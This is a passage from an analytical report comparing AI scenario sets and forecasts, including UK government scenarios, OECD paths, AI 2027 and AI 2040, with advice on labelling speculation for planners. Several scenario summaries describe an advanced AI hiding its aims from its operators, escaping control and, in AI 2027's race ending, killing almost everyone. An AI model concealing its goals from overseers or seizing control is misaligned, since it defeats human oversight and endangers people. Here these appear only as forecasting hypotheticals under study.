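| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open models are about as good as closed ones. A 5 for security means that AI systems stay under human control and that misuse is rarer and less severe. The scores are rough. An annex gives Slow Burn an access score of 2.

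In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and current designs reach their limits. Businesses adopt AI about as slowly as factories adopted electricity. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders find and fix flaws fast enough to contain most of the harm.

In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open models have almost caught up with closed ones. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and their attacks often disrupt critical infrastructure. Defenders generally fall behind.

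AI can do month-long projects in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allied countries have agreed on safety standards because of earlier accidents, people still supervise most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate the market and British firms rapidly replace staff with AI. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and so much of the profit goes overseas that UK growth falls.

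The Take-Off scenario begins when AI automates the research that improves it. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all mental work. The most advanced system hides its aims from its operators, who dismiss warnings because they fear losing a race with China.

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score, but defences that would add little in Slow Burn could keep hospitals open in Open Frontier. Officials therefore need to track how far open models lag behind closed ones.

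The office describes several limits of the scenarios. They assume no new UK government policy, the real future may mix several of them, and social effects such as loneliness have no axis of their own. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, but accepts that laws, distrust or a shortage of computing power could prevent this.

### How the first set aged

All five original uncertainties are still in the 2026 edition, though some have new names. The stories changed much more.

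| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption cut from 2 to 1, access raised |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability cut from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

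Some of these changes correct the original work. The Government Office for Science raised adoption in the workforce scenario because AI can't displace many workers unless many firms use it. It cut the safety score in the "AI on a Knife Edge" scenario because that scenario describes systems escaping control. The consistency check should have caught both problems in 2023, since neither depended on later events.

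Other changes respond to events. The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the greatest advances take longer. But readers can't measure progress by comparing scores between editions, because the scale shifts as the technology improves. In the 2026 edition, a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The lowest adoption score fell to 1 after ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025.

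The first set of scenarios had no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The remaining test is whether the five futures covered what happened, and a set that ranges from disappointment to loss of control is almost certain to pass. A stricter test would be whether the set drew officials' attention to something they would otherwise have missed, but that would require a record of what they believed beforehand.

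Speed of publication also matters because, if time horizons double every seven months, they grow about sixfold in a year and a half. The office developed the first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025.

The new edition's two slowdown scenarios may already be going out of date. In both, AI in 2030 completes software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. By Faisal's account, METR found in November 2026 that recent models could already complete tasks of about a week, although they succeeded only half the time. The scenarios assume greater reliability, so the comparison isn't exact, but a slowdown that starts in 2028 now looks likely to leave AI more capable than the office describes.

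### The OECD's four paths

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its scenarios around the single question of how fast AI will improve. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths based on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of METR's time horizons.

| Path | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks done half the time by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
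|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

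The days in this table are 24 hours long. The extrapolation starts from 137 minutes, METR's original estimate for GPT-5, and reaches about 585 hours, or 24 days, after eight doublings. That is three and a half months of full-time work, so an official who read "24 days" as working days would underestimate the figure by a factor of three.

In the accelerating path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". If it were 3%, AI would reach the level they describe for 2030 in 2034, and if it were 30%, in 2027. The scenario shows what acceleration would look like, but its date depends on the percentage the OECD team chose.

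The stalling path became outdated even faster than the UK's slow scenarios. It levels off at tasks that take about four and a half hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about seven hours. That is above METR's noise-corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, but well below a week of work. AI could still stall in other abilities, and the OECD paper is more useful for those.

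Hobbs and colleagues rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. The abilities are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, judging one's own reasoning, memory and learning, vision, handling objects and controlling robots. In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on all of them. If progress continues, six of the nine reach 4, but if it slows, only language does. Each path has two variants in which abilities grow unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but can't learn much on the job, and in "Digital-Only AI" they remain poor at physical work.

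The four main paths assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to one another as they do now. They also leave out who controls AI and how people use it, except where investment or public caution changes the pace of progress. An official could use them to estimate what attackers' software might be able to do, but would need the UK scenarios to consider who might have that software.

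The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar range. By 2030, progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up its own development. The review assesses evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards but does not develop full scenarios for society. Its agreement with the OECD paper is weak confirmation, because Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed and the review's writing team advised on the paper.

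### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with ten endings between them, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Readers can see how the same scenario can end differently depending on early choices, which a table of scores for 2030 can't show.

The think tank published more detail about its method than the UK office did. According to the Centre for Future Generations, staff first listed 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions. They then removed those they saw mainly as causes or consequences of others, which left nine. They cut an invasion of Taiwan because it would have its effects through chip supply and rivalry between the United States and China, and job losses because they depend on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK office instead gave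 jobs their own axis.

Each of the nine factors is a yes-or-no question with a defined threshold. AI research counts as automated, for example, if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU. Precise thresholds make it easier to check later which scenario occurred, but a speed-up of 2.9 times and no speed-up both count as "no".

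Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The centre lists four rules for discarding some of them.

| Discarded combination | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align AI with its developer's goals | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a safety agreement | The leads contradict each other unless countries coordinate |
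| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy |
| A US–China AI race without automated AI research | AI would not become urgent enough for national security |

The four rules leave 210 of the original 512 combinations. Automated AI research appears in 168 of those 210, or 80%, compared with half of the original set, so the rules skew the set towards rapid progress before anyone has written a story. Because 210 futures are far too many to publish, the centre's staff grouped them into about ten types and decided which ones were essential. The final five therefore depended more on the staff's judgement than on the consistency check.

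The rule about open models excludes the future in which these models are powerful and safeguards against misuse work. The centre says it left this future out "not because it is unlikely" but to focus on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is a reasonable way to prepare for danger, but a minister who reads all five scenarios could wrongly conclude that every plausible future with powerful open models includes a disaster. The coding published with the rule also excludes the opposite case, in which the safeguards fail. This is probably a mistake, and readers can find it only because the centre published its rules.

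| Source | What varies | What stays fixed | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six factors, scored from 1 to 5 | UK government policy | Probabilities, and highly capable AI that few people adopt |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The pace of AI progress | The relative pace of different abilities, except in the variants | Probabilities, and who controls and uses AI |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The pace of AI progress | No fixed storyline | Full stories about society |
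| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no factors | The definition and threshold of each factor | Open models without large-scale misuse |

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

The UK office put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work, and the OECD team declined to give any because AI's future is too uncertain. Scenarios can also be given probabilities that add up to one only if they exclude each other and together cover every possibility. The UK's scenarios can overlap or follow one another, so estimating the probability of Slow Burn would first require defining which futures count as Slow Burn.

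If nobody provides probabilities, though, readers may make up their own, most easily by assuming that all the scenarios are equally likely. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 UK set were about AI systems pursuing unintended goals, so a reader who gave each scenario a 20% chance would put the chance of that outcome at 40%. After the office merged the two, the same reader would put it at 20%, although the merger provided no new evidence about AI.

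In 2001, climate scientists argued over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge the risk of dangerous warming without probabilities, and that if specialists refused to estimate them, people who knew less would guess.

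It is easy to misjudge how likely an outcome is. Suppose emissions may be low, medium or high, and the climate's response to them may be weak, medium or strong. If the two factors count equally, the nine combinations produce five levels of warming. Three combinations produce the middle level and only one produces the highest. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the highest level has a probability of one in nine, but a reader who assumed all five levels were equally likely would put it at one in five.

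Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Nature* that nobody could supply the probabilities Schneider wanted. Probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the twenty-first century happens only once, so nobody can measure how often a country would abandon coal. They feared that people would mistake subjective estimates for scientific findings.

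The disagreement is partly about what a probability is. Schneider accepted that the estimates would be subjective, as forecasters do when they give a probability for a single event. Such estimates are more useful when people can check them. People can check estimates about AI in 2030 within a few years, but they must wait until 2100 to check some climate scenarios. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is therefore weaker for a question such as whether AI will do month-long projects by 2028. It is still strong for a story with dozens of details, since there is no record of how accurately people judge such stories.

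At a workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, forecasters attached probabilities to the drivers of scenarios. Planners can check forecasts about single drivers against later events and still write stories that combine the drivers.

Combining the probabilities is harder because one driver can depend on another, so forecasters should estimate the second driver's probability separately for each outcome of the first. Suppose they give a 50% chance that AI can do month-long projects by 2028 and a 40% chance that open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Catching up may be easier for open models if progress slows. If their chance of catching up is 60% when AI can't do such projects and 20% when it can, their overall chance is still 40%, but the chance of both outcomes is 10%, not the 20% that comes from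 multiplying the original estimates.

Probabilities for drivers would help with the hospital budget, provided the planners published them separately from the stories. Officials would need to know how likely it is that attackers can get a capable model and that defenders fall behind. They could set the budget without knowing the chance that every detail of Open Frontier comes true, including the fall in AI companies' share prices.

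### How a high-emissions pathway became the default

Climate research also shows how readers can misuse a scenario without an assigned probability. Around 2011, modellers published four standard greenhouse gas pathways so that research groups could compare their results. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. It assumes no climate policy, rapid population growth and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use. When modellers chose this pathway, it was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios they had collected.

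Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The mistake was understandable, because the pathway assumed no new climate policy and no label showed that it was extreme even among pathways with that assumption. Many readers then took studies of RCP8.5 to describe where the world was heading.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in a *Nature* commentary, criticised this use of the pathway. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also wanted modellers to say how plausible their pathways were. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent developments in energy.

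Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 as useful for planning up to mid-century, and found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the pathway. This match does little to support the pathway's assumptions about coal in 2100, because pathways can have similar emissions in the early decades and still differ widely by the end of the century. RCP8.5 can also still help an engineer test how a flood barrier would perform in an extreme case.

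The UK's AI scenarios could be misread in a similar way, because they also assume no new policy. The office describes AI progress in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy as continuing, and a busy reader could take either as the government's forecast. Readers often favour the middle of a range even when it comes without probabilities. The experts interviewed by Hobbs and colleagues mostly described capabilities in 2030 that matched the two middle paths, although all of them considered a wider range plausible. The risk of readers settling on the middle is somewhat lower with the UK set, because its two scenarios with middling capability have very different results for jobs.

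### Who chooses and what is missing

A different group of experts might have chosen different scenarios. Thirteen UK government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 edition. The 16 outside experts came mainly from universities, think tanks and companies in Britain and the United States, including Google DeepMind and IBM. None was from a Chinese institution, although China's decisions affect every scenario. A group that included Chinese AI developers might have disagreed about how their government would react to a US lead.

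The projects also share people and ideas. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on the UK scenarios. The OECD interviewed Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the UK scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team and saw the UK office's use of morphological analysis as support for using the method itself. If all these groups describe an AI race between the United States and China, they may be repeating a shared idea rather than reaching it independently.

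The most important gap for hospitals in the table of UK scores is that no scenario combines AI that can just about do month-long projects with defenders who have fallen behind, which is the case the hospital budget is meant to cover. Both scenarios with AI at that level have a security score of 4 or 5. Security is poor only where AI progress has slowed or where AI already outperforms experts at nearly everything. The office's account of how the factors interact doesn't rule out the missing combination, and the office expects security to lag behind capability.

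Departments can widen such gaps when they choose which scenarios to use. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning, taking advanced AI as given and keeping Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those scenarios suited its questions about how the health system could use and pay for AI, but the department left out Open Frontier, in which attackers outpace defenders. Officials responsible for hospital networks should restore that scenario and add a variant of it in which AI can do month-long projects.

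### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Supporters of scenario planning often cite Shell, whose planners had considered a sudden rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973. One company's success is weak evidence, since firms whose scenarios missed a crisis have less reason to publicise them.

Experiments on scenario exercises have had mixed results. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that students who went through one were less influenced by how a choice was worded. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises could make experts' forecasts less coherent. After imagining several futures in detail, experts raised the probability of each, until the total exceeded 100%.

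The UK office reports that departments use its scenarios widely and keep asking for them. Officials evidently find the scenarios helpful, but they might find a persuasive story helpful even if it led them to a worse decision. To test whether the scenarios improve decisions, the office could give several teams the same policy problem, provide scenarios to only some of them, and ask independent specialists to judge the plans without knowing which teams had used scenarios. The specialists could check, for example, whether a team had noticed that its hospitals all depended on the same backup supplier.

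## Stating the speculation openly

Every projection contains guesses as well as evidence. Officials can allow for a guess if the analyst points it out, but guesses are often presented in a form that looks like evidence, such as a smooth curve or a precise date.

### Where the guesses are

An analyst who publishes a single growth curve is making a guess about the future. For example, the four curves fitted to METR's data give very different dates for when AI will be able to complete month-long tasks, ranging from late 2027 to practically never.

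A parameter set by judgement can matter just as much. The AI Futures Model needs a figure for the 80% time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut this figure from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months brings the projected date forward by about six months. Readers who doubt the reason can add the six months back only because the update lists the change separately.

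Many projections also assume that governments will do nothing new. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the same three forecasters admitted they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for a government slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. They now forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. A minister considering a slowdown therefore can't treat those dates as predictions of what will happen.

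A forecast that AI will level off also depends on guesses, even though it sounds more cautious. Suppose an adviser tells the hospital officials that AI will be no better at software in 2028 than it is now. The adviser is assuming that the growth METR has measured since 2019 will stop within months, and that attackers won't find better ways to use the systems they already have. Both assumptions could turn out to be true. But the adviser should still name a cause, such as a shortage of chips, and a test result that would prove the forecast wrong, just as officials would ask of someone who predicted a disaster.

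### The conjunction problem

A detailed story contains many guesses. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The chance that all ten steps happen is higher if they tend to happen together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research goes well, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and that otherwise each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 31%. It can't exceed 80%, however closely the steps are linked.

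Readers, however, tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, yet the average estimate was 0.47% when the question mentioned an invasion and 0.14% when it didn't. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

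People make this error less often when they count cases. In another of the paper's experiments, the share of participants who made it fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter when the question asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. An analyst could likewise ask a minister how many of 100 possible futures would include every event in a story.

Critics can misuse the same arithmetic to make any forecast look absurd, by splitting it into 20 steps and giving each a modest probability. A fair critic estimates each step's chance given that the earlier steps have happened, and also counts other routes to the same result. If 20 mutually exclusive stories each have a 2% chance, and all of them end with attackers shutting down hospitals, the chance of a shutdown is at least 40%, and the hospital budget depends on that total.

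### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story about AI. In it, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, has AI that masters programming in early 2027 and is far better than people at all mental work by December. The team published the story on 3 April 2025 and said it aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which probably also made it more convincing than its evidence justifies.

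The team published supplements on computing power, security, timelines, the speed of the final acceleration, and the goals AI might have. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on these forecasts. The team made the computing forecast early and copied it into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. They finished the timelines and acceleration forecasts late, when moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work, so these forecasts mainly explain the reasoning behind dates already in the draft.

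Lifland was open about how unlikely some details are. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the specific goals it has in the story. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone, but Lifland thinks the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans is less than 50%. If those two details were independent, the chance of both would be at most about 10%, even if everything else in the story were certain.

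Always choosing the most likely event would not have solved the problem, because the story would then include nothing extraordinary. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over the story's 33 months, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, even though any particular one will probably be wrong.

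The story splits in late 2027, when a committee of officials and company staff sees signs that the AI has aims of its own. In the "race" ending, which the team considered more likely, the committee carries on and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote both partly to show what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Two endings only partly fix this, because they share everything up to the committee's vote, including the assumption that AI will master programming in early 2027.

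The best defence of such detail is that it exposes gaps. The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. A vague recommendation to "slow down if necessary" would have hidden that difficulty. The failure may reflect the limits of the writers' imagination as much as those of diplomacy, but other people can now try to write such an ending.

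### The year in the title

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident forecast. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the story's introduction explaining this distinction and saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive.

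After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that they compared an old most likely year, 2027, with a new result of a different kind. They also attributed the new result to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs and a label beside the graph gave Lifland's name. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later, from 2031 to January 2035. Measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 makes Kokotajlo's change look about a year larger than it was.

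By November 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and their most important evidence is METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

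Others are more cautious. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. thezvi also considers a plan bad if it fails whenever the crucial events come later, a

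standard that a hospital plan should meet too.

### Grading the first year

The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* because the story contains numbers and dates. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
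|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | Two versions of the prediction | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the chart the authors originally shared contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of their model but well behind that chart.

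The overall figure also depends on how the authors combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. This gives 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. Dividing 32 by 0.58 and by 0.84 gives 55 and 38 months, so the choice of average alone moves the date from November 2029 to June 2028.

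In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to 70–90% and used 75% when calculating new dates. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the old one because they had dropped some out-of-date predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, one of the story's clearest misses. They also reported new misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story, and a survey showed no rise in how much AI was on the public's mind.

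A critique on the blog Second Thoughts focused on how much AI speeds up AI research, which it called the most important part of the forecast. The forecasters had graded this at only 17%. They replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, which shifted the whole line down but left its slope similar. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the story has AI multiplying research speed by 1.2 at the start and by 1.5 at the first check, while the revised estimates are 1.0 and 1.25. The revised gain is 0.25 instead of 0.3, or 83% of the predicted gain. But measured from the original starting point of 1.2, the gain is only 0.05, or 17%. The reply is reasonable, though an error about the starting point still means the real world is behind the story.

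*AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. A reader of the critique pointed out that accurate predictions about the ordinary part don't show that the leap will follow. Dividing the remaining months by 75% assumes that the leap will come but take a third longer. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the rival views before the leap, but agrees that it may not be obvious. Benchmarks alone can't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect the same rise in scores can disagree about AGI because they disagree about what the scores measure.

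Nobody can yet grade some of the most important claims. The story depends on whether the AI secretly has aims of its own, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

### AI 2040

The same group published *AI 2040* in July 2026 and called it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it presents the later effects as predictions of what would follow if they did. Because the forecast is conditional, nobody can score it unless the agreement happens.

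The year in *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely date for AGI, while the year in *AI 2040* is when AGI would arrive under their policy. An official who read only the titles might conclude that the group had moved its forecast back by 13 years.

The newer story labels its assumptions and speculation more clearly. One supplement lists the plan's assumptions, and ideas about governing space appear under the heading "Speculative Analysis". Readers can still find assumptions missing from the list. In a comment on the *AI 2040* announcement, one reader objected that it covers many scenarios but leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies, and asked for at least a list of its political assumptions. The reader could spot the omission because the plan was specific enough to show who would own what.

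### Labelling each claim

Analysts can apply the same separation to every claim in a projection by giving it one of four labels. A *measured* claim reports something that people have observed. An *extrapolated* claim follows if a past pattern continues. An *assumed* claim is one that the writer takes as given. An *invented* claim is a detail that makes the story concrete, and other details would serve equally well. A memo to the hospital officials might contain this paragraph:

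> AI systems can now do software projects that take a person a week. By early 2028 they will manage projects that take a month. Criminals will have equally capable open models within a few months, and hospital defences will not be ready. On a Friday in October 2028, a gang will shut down 40 hospitals before noon.

| Claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do week-long projects | Measured | Reports of METR's November 2026 results, at a 50% success rate on test tasks |
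| AI will do month-long projects by early 2028 | Extrapolated | Two more doublings, at seven months each |
| Criminals will soon have equally capable models | Assumed | Open models stay close behind and no government restricts them |
| Hospital defences will not be ready | Assumed | Spending stays at its present level |
| A gang shuts down 40 hospitals on a Friday | Invented | None |

The memo states all five claims in the same confident tone, but the table shows that its warning depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which the officials can make false by funding the defences. A conclusion should have the same label as the weakest claim it depends on. "Hospitals will face month-long AI attacks in 2028" should therefore be labelled "assumed", even though part of it is based on a measurement.

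Officials can check the last row by deleting it. The case for spending should be just as strong without the gang and the Friday. If it depends on 40 hospitals failing at once, because that is more than the ambulance service could handle, then the number is really an assumption and needs a basis. An honest version of the memo would be duller:

> In METR's tests, AI systems complete week-long software tasks about half the time. If the trend since 2019 continues, they will complete month-long tasks at the same rate in early 2028. This plan assumes that criminals get similar systems soon afterwards and that hospital defences stay as they are. An attack could, for example, shut down several hospitals on the same day.

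The labels simplify. Even METR's measurements have wide error ranges, so a "measured" claim still needs its margin of error beside it.

### Testing the assumptions

A long projection may contain dozens of assumptions, and officials need to know which ones to worry about. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this with the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the life of the plan).

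Suppose the health ministry plans to install backup systems within 18 months of the first public test in which AI completes a month-long break-in. The plan assumes that criminals will take at least 18 months to get the same ability. This assumption is load-bearing, because the backups would arrive too late if it were false, and vulnerable, because someone could steal the model before any public test. For each such assumption, the planners choose a signpost, which is an early sign of failure, such as the theft of a leading model. They also choose a shaping action to make failure less likely, such as requiring developers to improve their security, and a hedging action to limit the damage, such as training staff to work from paper records. The method is helpful under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability, but it can't help with assumptions that the planners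 fail to notice.

Sensitivity auditing helps reviewers find a model's unstated assumptions. Sensitivity analysis shows how a model's output changes when its inputs change. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues extended it in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013) to examine why the model was built and how people use its results. Auditors also check for false precision and ask, among other things, whether the mathematics is there to inform or to impress and whether the model answers the right question.

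Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which compared AI with the human brain, contains an error that such a review could catch. According to a later review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecast was close on spending and the price of computing power, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold increase in efficiency. The 30% estimate came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already been made. Cotra had said in the forecast that she was least sure of this input.

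An analyst who changes one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs untested, and so can miss much of what could go wrong. If each uncertain input is one dimension of a cube with the default settings at the centre, one-at-a-time changes never leave the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two inputs, this ball is a circle covering 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only about 0.25% of the volume.

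An auditor could apply these questions to the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI currently speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Counting only that share of the increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If AI caused half of the increase, the result is 1.45. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3, which at 80% gives results from 1.24 to 2.6. The auditor would then ask whether one company's figures should set the date for the whole industry, given OpenAI's smaller increase.

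### Fixed words for probabilities

Ordinary words can hide a forecast's uncertainty even after an analyst has calculated it. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, later asked what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies now give such words fixed meanings, though these often differ between the two. The IPCC's scale comes from guidance to its authors, and the agencies' from Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis.

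| Probability | IPCC wording | ICD 203 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 38.5% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

The difference between the scales could decide the hospital budget. The merged forecast in the earlier example gave a 38.5% chance that AI will manage month-long projects by the end of 2028, and the defences were worth funding if that chance was above 30%. A minister might refuse the money after hearing "unlikely" from an intelligence analyst but approve it after hearing "about as likely as not" from a climate scientist, even though both advisers would have used their scales correctly.

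Both systems also separate probability from confidence in the evidence. The 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads rests on excellent evidence, while a 50% chance of AGI by some date may reflect little more than a lack of evidence either way. Under ICD 203, analysts must not state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, much as the claim table does.

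### Forecasts written for scoring

A forecast is easier to check if it names an event, a threshold and a deadline. Companies' public predictions often leave these out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 into a testable claim and gives it a chance of about 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

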